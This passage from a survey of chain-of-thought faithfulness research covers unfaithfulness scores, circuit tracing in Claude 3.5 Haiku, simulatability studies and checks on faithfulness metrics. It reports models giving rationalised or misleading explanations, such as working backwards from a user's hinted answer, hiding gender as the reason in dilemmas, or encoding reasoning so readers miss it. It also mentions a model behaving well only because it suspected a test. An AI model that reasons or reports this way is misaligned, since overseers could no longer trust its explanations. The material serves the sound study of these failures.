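The tests so far can fail to distinguish an unfaithful chain from a wasteful one. If a model explores a dead end and abandons it, deleting that text won't change the answer, even though the text may accurately record what the model did. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) separates these cases by comparing two kinds of dependence.

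They first have a capable language model work out which earlier sentences each sentence logically needs. Then they measure how much the reasoning model's predictions for a sentence change when it can see only those supporting sentences, and how much they change again when it can see none of the earlier reasoning. The question stays visible throughout. If *D*₁ is the dependence on earlier sentences outside the logical support and *D*₂ is the dependence on the support itself, then

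unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

Inefficiency is the share of the total dependence that belongs to sentences that don't lead to the answer. The spoon question gives a small example, with invented numbers:

| Sentence | Logical support | Dependence on support | Other dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Metals conduct heat. | Question only | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The copper handle conducts heat. | Sentence 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
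| 3. Soup is often salty. | Question only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Answer: yes | Sentence 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Here *D*₁ is 0.4 and *D*₂ is 1.4, so unfaithfulness is 0.4/1.8 ≈ 0.22. No later step depends on sentence 3, which accounts for 0.2 of the total, so inefficiency is 0.2/1.8 ≈ 0.11. The score for the answer alone is 0.2/1.0 = 0.20.

To check the measure, Liu and colleagues told a 30-billion-parameter model that an expert agreed with its original answer, and instructed it not to mention this. As in a hint test, they expected the answer to depend partly on something the chain left out. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of math problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set, while unfaithfulness across the whole chain did not rise. When they secretly supplied an outline of the solution instead, unfaithfulness across the whole chain did rise, though only from 17.7% to 18.9%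 on the first set.

Inefficiency changed more in response to the prompt. On the first set of problems, it fell from 35.6% to 17.7% when the prompt told the model to avoid redundant steps, and rose to 48.5% when the prompt told it to expand on them. Deleting all the steps that led nowhere changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. A researcher who used only deletion would have trouble telling these steps from rationalizations.

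The scores can't replace hint tests, because they compare sentences within the chain. If the position model ignored its whole chain and answered from the order of the options, its answer wouldn't depend on earlier sentences, so there would be no dependence to classify as faithful or unfaithful. The results also rely on another model to judge what follows from what. The scores were not consistently related to whether answers were correct, although less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain.

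### What happens inside the model

All these measurements concern the effects of the written reasoning and don't show how the model came to write it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", internal signals that often correspond to recognizable concepts such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". The copy let them graph which features influence which on a given prompt. They then checked the graph by suppressing or replacing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as expected.

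For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main paths. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other worked out the last digit exactly, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When a user asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method. That explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it says the model carried a digit, where the graph shows a rough estimate instead. Barez and colleagues say shortcuts like this make an explanation "lossy, not false", but the claim about carrying seems false.

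Changing the text could not have exposed the difference, because the model gave its explanation after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues instead tested the last-digit feature on a different task, completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The model predicted 1995, in effect adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does this arithmetic.

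They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to describe addition in different ways. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but nobody showed it how to add internally. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes the same point in plainer language. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* provides separate evidence that models add in unfamiliar ways. It found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix, and it proposes that they add by manipulating this helix, much like turning the hands of a clock.

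The trigonometry problem is more troubling because the misleading text came before the answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it couldn't compute the cosine directly. The user had said the answer was 4, and the graph showed the model working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get the 0.8 that it wrote down for the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

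Lindsey and colleagues also changed the suggested answer, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 whatever the user suggested, and its graph showed a real calculation. An experimenter without access to the model's internals could have changed the suggestion and found that the user's remark controlled the result, but the graph also shows how the remark controlled it.

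This chain might easily pass a test of dependence. If a researcher changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well multiply by 5 and answer 3. The answer would then depend on the text exactly as the text implies, but the chain would still hide where the 0.8 came from. Jia and Mu say explicitly that their method tests the link from the text to the answer, not the link from the computation to the text.

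Tracing is more direct evidence, but it covers very little. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs couldn't show why the model paid attention to the user's remark. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that tracing a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and a chain of thought can run to thousands of words. The two cases show that such mismatches occur, but not how often.

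### Systems that are faithful by construction

Another approach is to build a system whose answer has to come from the explanation. Lanham and colleagues describe work by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it to produce the answer. For the television problem, the program could multiply 0.24 by 0.30, and the interpreter would return 0.072. Unlike a language model, the interpreter can't ignore the program and answer from memory.

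That guarantee covers only what happens after the program is written. In the trigonometry problem, the model could write a program that sets the cosine to 0.8, multiplies it by 5 and prints 4. The interpreter would carry out every line, but the user's remark would still have determined the result. The guarantee also doesn't cover the program's comments or variable names, although they may be what makes the program convincing. An interpreter skips the comments and gives the same result whether a variable is called "cosine" or "guess".

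Antonia Creswell and colleagues divided the work differently. Their language model selects statements from a text, then draws an inference in a separate context that contains only those statements. The second step can't use a passage that the first step left out, though it can still use anything the model learned in training. The model may also select statements because they support an answer it was already likely to give, a problem shared by systems that select snippets of a document. Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning after the fact may occur in all of these systems.

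Entailment trees can also take part in choosing an answer, as they do in Entailer, the system by Tafjord and colleagues that scores each candidate by its direct score or its proof score, whichever is higher. This doesn't mean that a tree decides every answer. Suppose the candidates have these invented scores:

| Candidate | Direct score | Proof score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handle gets warm. | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
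| The handle stays cold. | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Without proofs, the system would answer that the handle stays cold. The tree about copper changes the answer to "warm", so the system chose "warm" because of the tree. If the direct score for "stays cold" were 0.30, "warm" would win with or without the tree. A user could tell the two cases apart by running the selection again without the proof scores, but not by reading the tree.

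When the tree does decide the answer, it shows how the scores combined but not why those premises were chosen. Entailer starts from a candidate answer and searches for premises that would support it, so even a false candidate gets the strongest support the generator can find. When a false candidate loses, it is mostly because the neural network gives its premises low scores, which the tree doesn't explain.

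This guarantee is weaker than the phrase "faithful by construction" suggests, but it is still useful. A doctor or engineer can check a short program or a list of premises and be sure that the final step used nothing else. Learning why the model chose those premises requires other evidence, such as a test with a planted hint or a look at the model's internals.

### Dependence is not meaning

A model can use its written reasoning in a way that a reader would not expect. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. Everything on the board affects what the person does next, but the person leaves much of their thinking off the board and may write in a private code.

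Their example of such a code is another program for the Catalan numbers. It adds 10 to every number before printing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtracts 10 whenever it reads a number back. It reports the right answer, 42, and that answer depends completely on the numbers it printed. If someone changes the 24 to 25, the answer becomes 44.

Such a program would therefore do well on the early answering and added mistakes tests. Paraphrasing the reasoning wouldn't reveal the code either if the numbers stayed the same. Language models may not do anything so systematic unless they are trained to, and Lanham and colleagues found no sign that their model's accuracy relied on information hidden in the wording. But Levy and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still give accurate answers.

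A change in the answer is more informative when someone has predicted what the new answer should be. In the television problem, replacing 24% with 20% led the model to calculate 6%, as a reader would expect, which suggests that it took "20%" to mean 20%. With the coded Catalan numbers, a reader who read the altered list literally and applied the usual rule would predict 1,024, but the program would output 44.

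## Does the explanation help someone predict what the model will do?

An accurate account of how a model chose one answer should help an observer predict its answers to related questions. Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Unlike a rating, it depends on whether the observer's predictions match the model's later behavior.

Suppose a reader believes the copper tree and uses it to predict how each spoon model will answer four changed questions:

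| Changed question | Reader's prediction | Premise model | Position model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver spoon, "yes" listed first | yes | yes | yes |
| Wooden spoon, "yes" listed first | no | no | yes |
| Copper spoon, "no" listed first | yes | yes | no |
| Wooden spoon, "no" listed first | no | no | no |

The reader predicts all four correctly for the premise model but only two for the position model. A rater would have to give the two trees the same score because they are identical, but their scores on this test differ.

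### From the same question to a changed one

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two versions of the test in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

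Forward simulation fails if the explanation reveals the output. The copper tree ends with "the handle gets warm", so anyone can see that the model answered "yes". A line of gibberish ending in "so the answer is yes" would reveal the answer equally well. Peter Hase and colleagues described this problem, called leakage, in 2020.

Leakage is much less of a problem when people are asked about a different input from the one explained. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal showed people an edited input and had them predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested asking people to invent the edits themselves, which is harder to run at scale.

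Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to free-text explanations. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly isn't hard to find.

They had language models write ten related questions for each explanation of this kind, and discarded the questions that the explanation did not settle. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model answered as people expected:

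precision = correct predictions / questions that the explanation settles

A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it lets someone predict the model's answers to more varied questions. The two scores were almost unrelated.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, so a more lasting result is that precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations. The raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388, so disagreement among raters doesn't fully explain the near-zero correlation. Precision was also noisy, because only about six questions per explanation remained after filtering, but a strong relationship would probably still have shown up.

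### Why the gain matters more than the score

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret by itself. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, and someone who knows the subject may do much better without reading any explanation. In the spoon example, the tree's predictions about the premise model are perfect, but a reader who already knows that metals conduct heat would make the same four predictions without the tree.

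Researchers therefore have the observer predict twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

without the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

with the explanation: *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

where *P* is the predictor, *x* the original input, *y* the model's answer, *e* the explanation and *x*′ the changed input. The gain in accuracy is the explanation's contribution. Hong and Roth use the same two phases in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

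An experiment with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the gain can vary. Participants studied examples of an image classifier's behavior, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its output on new images. The new images came without heat maps, which could have revealed the answer. Each person took part in only one condition, so practice could not be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations.

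One classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. By the last session, participants who had studied heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted the classifier's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no heat maps. But none of the six methods tested helped participants predict the output of another classifier, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not which features it detected there, which is little use when the two animals look alike. The methods that did best on a deletion test of faithfulness were not the ones that helped people most.

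### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

The largest test of self-explanations is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), which covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They wanted a measure that would stay informative as models improve, and they doubt that tests that look for errors or susceptibility to hints will do so.

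Six of their seven datasets are tables of data about people, and the models predicted outcomes such as heart disease, income or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. In the six tables, the second question described another real entry that differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and education. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as predictors, first without the explanation and then with it.

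A predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, meaning the number of errors fell by 30%. A score of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

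All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Every predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
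| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. No model could realistically score 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimate that even a predictor that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would score only 77.8%.

Averages also hide failures on particular tasks. The normalized gain across all models was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%).

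The last column of the table shows how often models gave what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading explanations, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The rate ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models with reported figures. "Misleading" may be too strong for some of these explanations, because an explanation counts even if all five predictors were already wrong before reading it.

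One driving dilemma gives a clearer example. A car with failed brakes could hit a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that the number of deaths was equal and that staying on the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 stated a similar principle and also switched. Both models spared the women in both versions, but neither explanation mentioned gender.

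Each model answered each version only once, so a model with almost no preference between the options could have switched by chance. Even then, its stated principle would not have determined its answer. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. That may have been true, but an evaluator would need to sample the answer repeatedly before giving the model credit for the admission.

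### Would another model's explanation do as well?

A positive gain doesn't show that an explanation contains information specific to the model that wrote it. To check for such information, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

The model's own explanation helped more in every family, but not by much:

| Family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
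|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. The changed question gave her more education and more time at the company. GPT-5.2 then predicted she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five predictors got both models' answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were switched.

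Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. Their data do show an advantage for self-explanations, but an outsider's explanation produces 88% to 95% of the gain in the table. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the model reporting its own process. Outsiders may often guess the right reasons, since models trained on similar text probably weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

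Explanations may also help by making predictors more cautious about expecting a change. When the model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Mayne and colleagues count this as the explanation correcting an error, but any text that made the original answer look well founded might have a similar effect.

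### Behavior found in real prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for odd behavior in a collection of mostly real chatbot conversations, a less orderly task than predicting diagnoses from a short list of features. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt and had an AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, pick out an unexpected behavior. The investigator then edited the prompt in various ways and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

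For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers. The code takes two values named "max" and "min". When max is 10 and min is 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the values "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names evidently caused most of the mistakes.

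Another case is very similar to the position model. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought described the show as a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

#### Tools that read the model's internals

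Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behavior. They labeled a claim true if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by no more than 15. A predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

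- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about the activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features with short labels.

The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

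| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behavior, but hardly ever presented one as the cause of the other. The prose descriptions made that causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims the researchers checked.

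This result is surprising because the same kinds of tools had helped investigators find behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models. It covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let predictors alter the model's internals, since that would come close to running the experiment whose outcome they were supposed to predict. The result therefore provides little evidence about the tracing by Lindsey and colleagues, who suppressed features to check their conclusions.

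#### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They showed each model its own earlier responses and trained it to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior, using roughly 37,000 to 40,000 claims per model.

After training, both models were much better at predicting the results of new experiments, including those with prompts from a different source, and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's score. They also improved on hint tests, which the training had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the user's stated opinion would change its verdict on a personal dispute. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model still predicted a change far too rarely, doing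 so in only 11% of the cases where the verdict did change.

But the models may have learned about themselves much as an outsider would. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the same data about Qwen's behavior, Llama predicted that behavior as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama's behavior. This shows that a model can learn to predict itself without detectable help from privileged access. It doesn't directly contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because they compared written explanations by models without this training.

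Free-text explanations did less well. When the untrained Qwen models explained their odd behavior, the explanations helped none of the five predictors. Training the models to write better explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. It probably also matters that Karvonen and colleagues chose unexpected behaviors, for which a sensible-sounding explanation is most likely to be wrong.

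### Is prediction enough?

A simulatability score depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. In the data from Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of about 23%. Explanations also have to be easy to use. For the Qwen 3 models, short explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the raw chain of thought, which was over five times as long. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's full set of weights, which is a perfectly faithful description that no person could use to predict anything.

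A reader's background knowledge can cause errors in either direction. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that gives the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks but classifies pigs as non-omnivores. It would answer that pigs can't use chopsticks, which is consistent with its explanation, but a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores would predict the opposite. Subtracting the baseline doesn't correct this error, because the explanation prompted the wrong prediction.

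The choice of changed questions also affects the score. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain shrank as the second question became less similar to the first. They used real entries because artificial edits can produce nonsense, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. But real entries never separate features that always occur together, like the stripes and the savanna in the zebra example.

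An explanation can also lead to correct predictions without correctly describing the model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, which was wrong. On similar sums, that explanation would have perfect precision because it leads to the right predictions, and a gain of zero because the predictor can already add. A reader couldn't tell from either score that the explanation was wrong.

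Defenders reply that people need explanations to help them predict what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues argue that users mainly want to know how a model will behave on inputs similar to their own. Colin and colleagues go further, saying that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output correctly. A doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis would have changed if the patient were a different age has little use for a description of the model's internal arithmetic.

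This is a good reason to measure simulatability, but simulatability still differs from faithfulness. An outsider's explanation can help with prediction nearly as much as the model's own. And as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model can try the changed input. They think explanations are most valuable when no such check is available, for example when a model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test and never said so. There may be no edit that removes the suspicion without changing anything else, so a good record on checkable questions is at best indirect evidence that the model's explanation is faithful in such a case.

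## Do the faithfulness tests agree, and do they measure faithfulness?

Two tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives the film review "not funny, never exciting and rather dull" a 0.90 probability of being negative. Highlight A marks "rather dull", and highlight B marks "not" and "never". With invented scores, the deletion tests might come out like this:

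| | Score with only the highlight | Score without the highlight | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Highlight B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The two tests disagree about A and B, but not because of a measurement error. A does better on sufficiency because "rather dull" is enough for a negative verdict, while B does better on comprehensiveness because removing "not" and "never" leaves a review that calls the film funny and exciting.

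Shanklin and colleagues add a third test, called infidelity, for explanations that give every input feature a number. In their example, the number should equal the drop in the model's score when that feature is removed, and infidelity is the average squared difference between the two. They build a small model with four features and three explanations of one output, and each explanation scores best on a different test. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

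Tests of free-text explanations also disagree. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two tests to explanations by four language models on six sets of questions. The first test averages three scores:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model generated from it
- whether the model changes its answer after reading a version rewritten to support another answer
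- whether the model recognizes that it lacks information when key words are blacked out

The second test edits the explanation slightly so that it supports another answer, and checks whether the model switches to that answer. On average, the tests disagreed on 50.4% of the explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would. The rate for each set of questions was between 45.8% and 53.4%. The tests should agree more often than this, because one of the three scores in the first test is nearly the same as the whole second test.

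The rate of disagreement between the two tests depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. The first test gives a score from 0 to 1, and Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if its score was at or above the 75th percentile for that model and set of questions. This should pass about a quarter of the explanations, but on school math problems at least 63% of Mistral-7B's passed, since 158 of 250 passed the first test and failed the second. Presumably many scores were tied at the cutoff.

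The choice of test sometimes had large practical effects. When the researchers used the first test to select Mistral-7B's explanations as examples for a math prompt, its accuracy was 6 points lower than with randomly selected explanations, and with the second test it was 40 points lower.

### Checking a test against a known reason

Disagreement alone doesn't reveal which test is wrong, and researchers usually have no record of a model's true reason to compare with the results. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create cases in which they would know the reason. Their method has four steps:

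1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and create two edited versions of a model. One has the false information that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons.
2. Write an explanation to match each version, such as "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer."
3. Use the test to score both explanations on one of the edited models.
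4. Count how often the matching explanation gets the higher score.

The result, which they call diagnosticity, is

diagnosticity = pairs in which the matching explanation scores higher / all pairs

Random guessing would score 0.50. In the main experiment, the researchers edited two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, by putting the new facts in the prompt, and used four tasks. One task was to count the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. An edited model that classes the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture still answers two, but it counts the countertop instead of the grape.

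They checked seven tests, including the four by Lanham and colleagues that alter a chain of thought. Here are the results for those four and for CC-SHAP, a test described below, on two of the tasks:

| Test | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
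| Added mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

No test beat chance by a statistically significant margin on every task and model. The paraphrase test scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model, although Zaman and Srivastava write that no test did. Five of those eight results were significant, but the average was only about 0.55, so the test chose the wrong explanation, or neither, almost half the time.

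The filler results are more worrying than scores near 0.50 would be. The same test on the same task was right 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other, so something besides faithfulness must be affecting the results. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that, in the early-answering test, truncated explanations affect the model's answer because they are so unlike ordinary text. The dots used as filler could plausibly have the same effect.

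The other two tests, simulatability and the insertion of random words, scored between 0 and 0.077, probably because of how the study treats ties. Both tests give coarse results, so the matching and mismatched explanations often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The tests by Lanham and colleagues also scored poorly in their original yes-or-no form. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler test scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, compared with 0.824 when it used the change in the answer's probability. A very low score therefore means that a test rarely distinguishes the two explanations, not that it reliably favors the wrong one.

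The study also relies on the edits having worked. To test this, Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model gave the matching explanation a higher probability than the mismatched one. It almost always did on the fact-checking task, but it did so less than half the time on a task about capital cities, perhaps because the models had already learned the real capitals too well. This makes results from the capitals task hard to interpret. The hardest task, which required several steps of reasoning, had only 200 questions, so a test would have needed a score of about 0.56 or more to be distinguishable from chance.

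Even a successful edit shows only what information the model has, so the researchers have to assume that the model used it to answer the question. That assumption is reasonable for "Is Rihanna a singer?", but less so when the model could reach the same answer in several ways. The fact-checking results are the study's strongest evidence, and they show that a test that works on one model can't be trusted on another without checking it again.

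### Consistency between an answer and its explanation

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argued in 2024 that the existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings. For example, an explanation is inconsistent with the model's answer if it leaves out something that changed that answer. But even when the two are consistent, the model may have computed its answer in a way the explanation doesn't describe.

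They proposed CC-SHAP, which measures how closely the parts of the input that influenced the answer match the parts that influenced the explanation. It uses SHAP, which divides a model's output into contributions from each part of the input. As Zaman and Srivastava describe it, CC-SHAP first calculates how much each input token (a word or word piece) contributed to the answer. It then calculates how much each input token contributed to every token of the explanation, combines those results, and compares them with the contributions to the answer.

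Here is how this might look for the two copper-spoon models, with invented contributions:

| | "Copper" | "Hot soup" | The listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position model's answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Position model's tree | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Premise model's answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Premise model's tree | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The cosine similarity between the rows is 0.31 for the position model and 0.98 for the premise model. The trees are identical, but the measure separates the models because it depends on what influenced their answers. We also don't need to plant a hint or search the explanation for a particular word.

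CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency, though in more detail. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its answer and its schoolbook explanation presumably both depended on those two numbers, so the numbers' contributions to each could match closely even though the explanation described a method the model hadn't used. In the validation study, CC-SHAP did only slightly better than chance on fact-checking. On the capitals task, it scored 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen when the explanation came before the answer, but the edits were unreliable on that task.

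The objection is correct about what passing a test can prove. It matters less when an explanation fails a test, because an explanation that contradicts the model's behavior is wrong about something, whatever happened inside the model. The objection also applies less to methods that intervene inside the model. The unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues changes the model's weights, and Lindsey and colleagues check a mechanism proposed by their tracing by suppressing parts of the computation.

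Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that tests that alter the input are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and removing a comma can change its answer. This makes single results unreliable, but researchers can measure how often it happens. If removing a comma changes 5 answers in 100 and inserting an adjective changes 12, up to about 5 of those 12 changes may have nothing to do with the adjective's meaning.

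Their other argument is that a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still predict a review's sentiment after all the emotional words are removed. But they also acknowledge that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against the explanation. If the explanation attributes the prediction to those words, the test may have correctly shown that the explanation is unfaithful.

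### Is it unfaithful to leave out a hint?

Hint tests treat a chain of thought as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation involves many simultaneous influences, so a few sentences have to leave most of them out.

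They first ran ordinary hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the switched answers came with a chain that didn't mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to those chains. On the filler test, more than 20% of them counted as faithful in many settings, and 60% did in one. On the unlearning test, at least half of Llama-3.2-3B's chains that could be evaluated counted as faithful, for every set of questions and every kind of hint. Gemma-3-4B showed the reverse, with higher rates on the filler test and lower rates on the unlearning test.

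These results show that a chain can influence an answer without mentioning the hint. They are weaker evidence that the chain is faithful, partly because the filler test did so badly in the same researchers' validation study. A chain can also carry the hint's influence while concealing it, as the written cosine of 0.8 may have done in the trigonometry problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* separates the part of a hint's influence that passes through the chain from the part that bypasses it, and reports that even chains that didn't mention the hint carried some of its influence.

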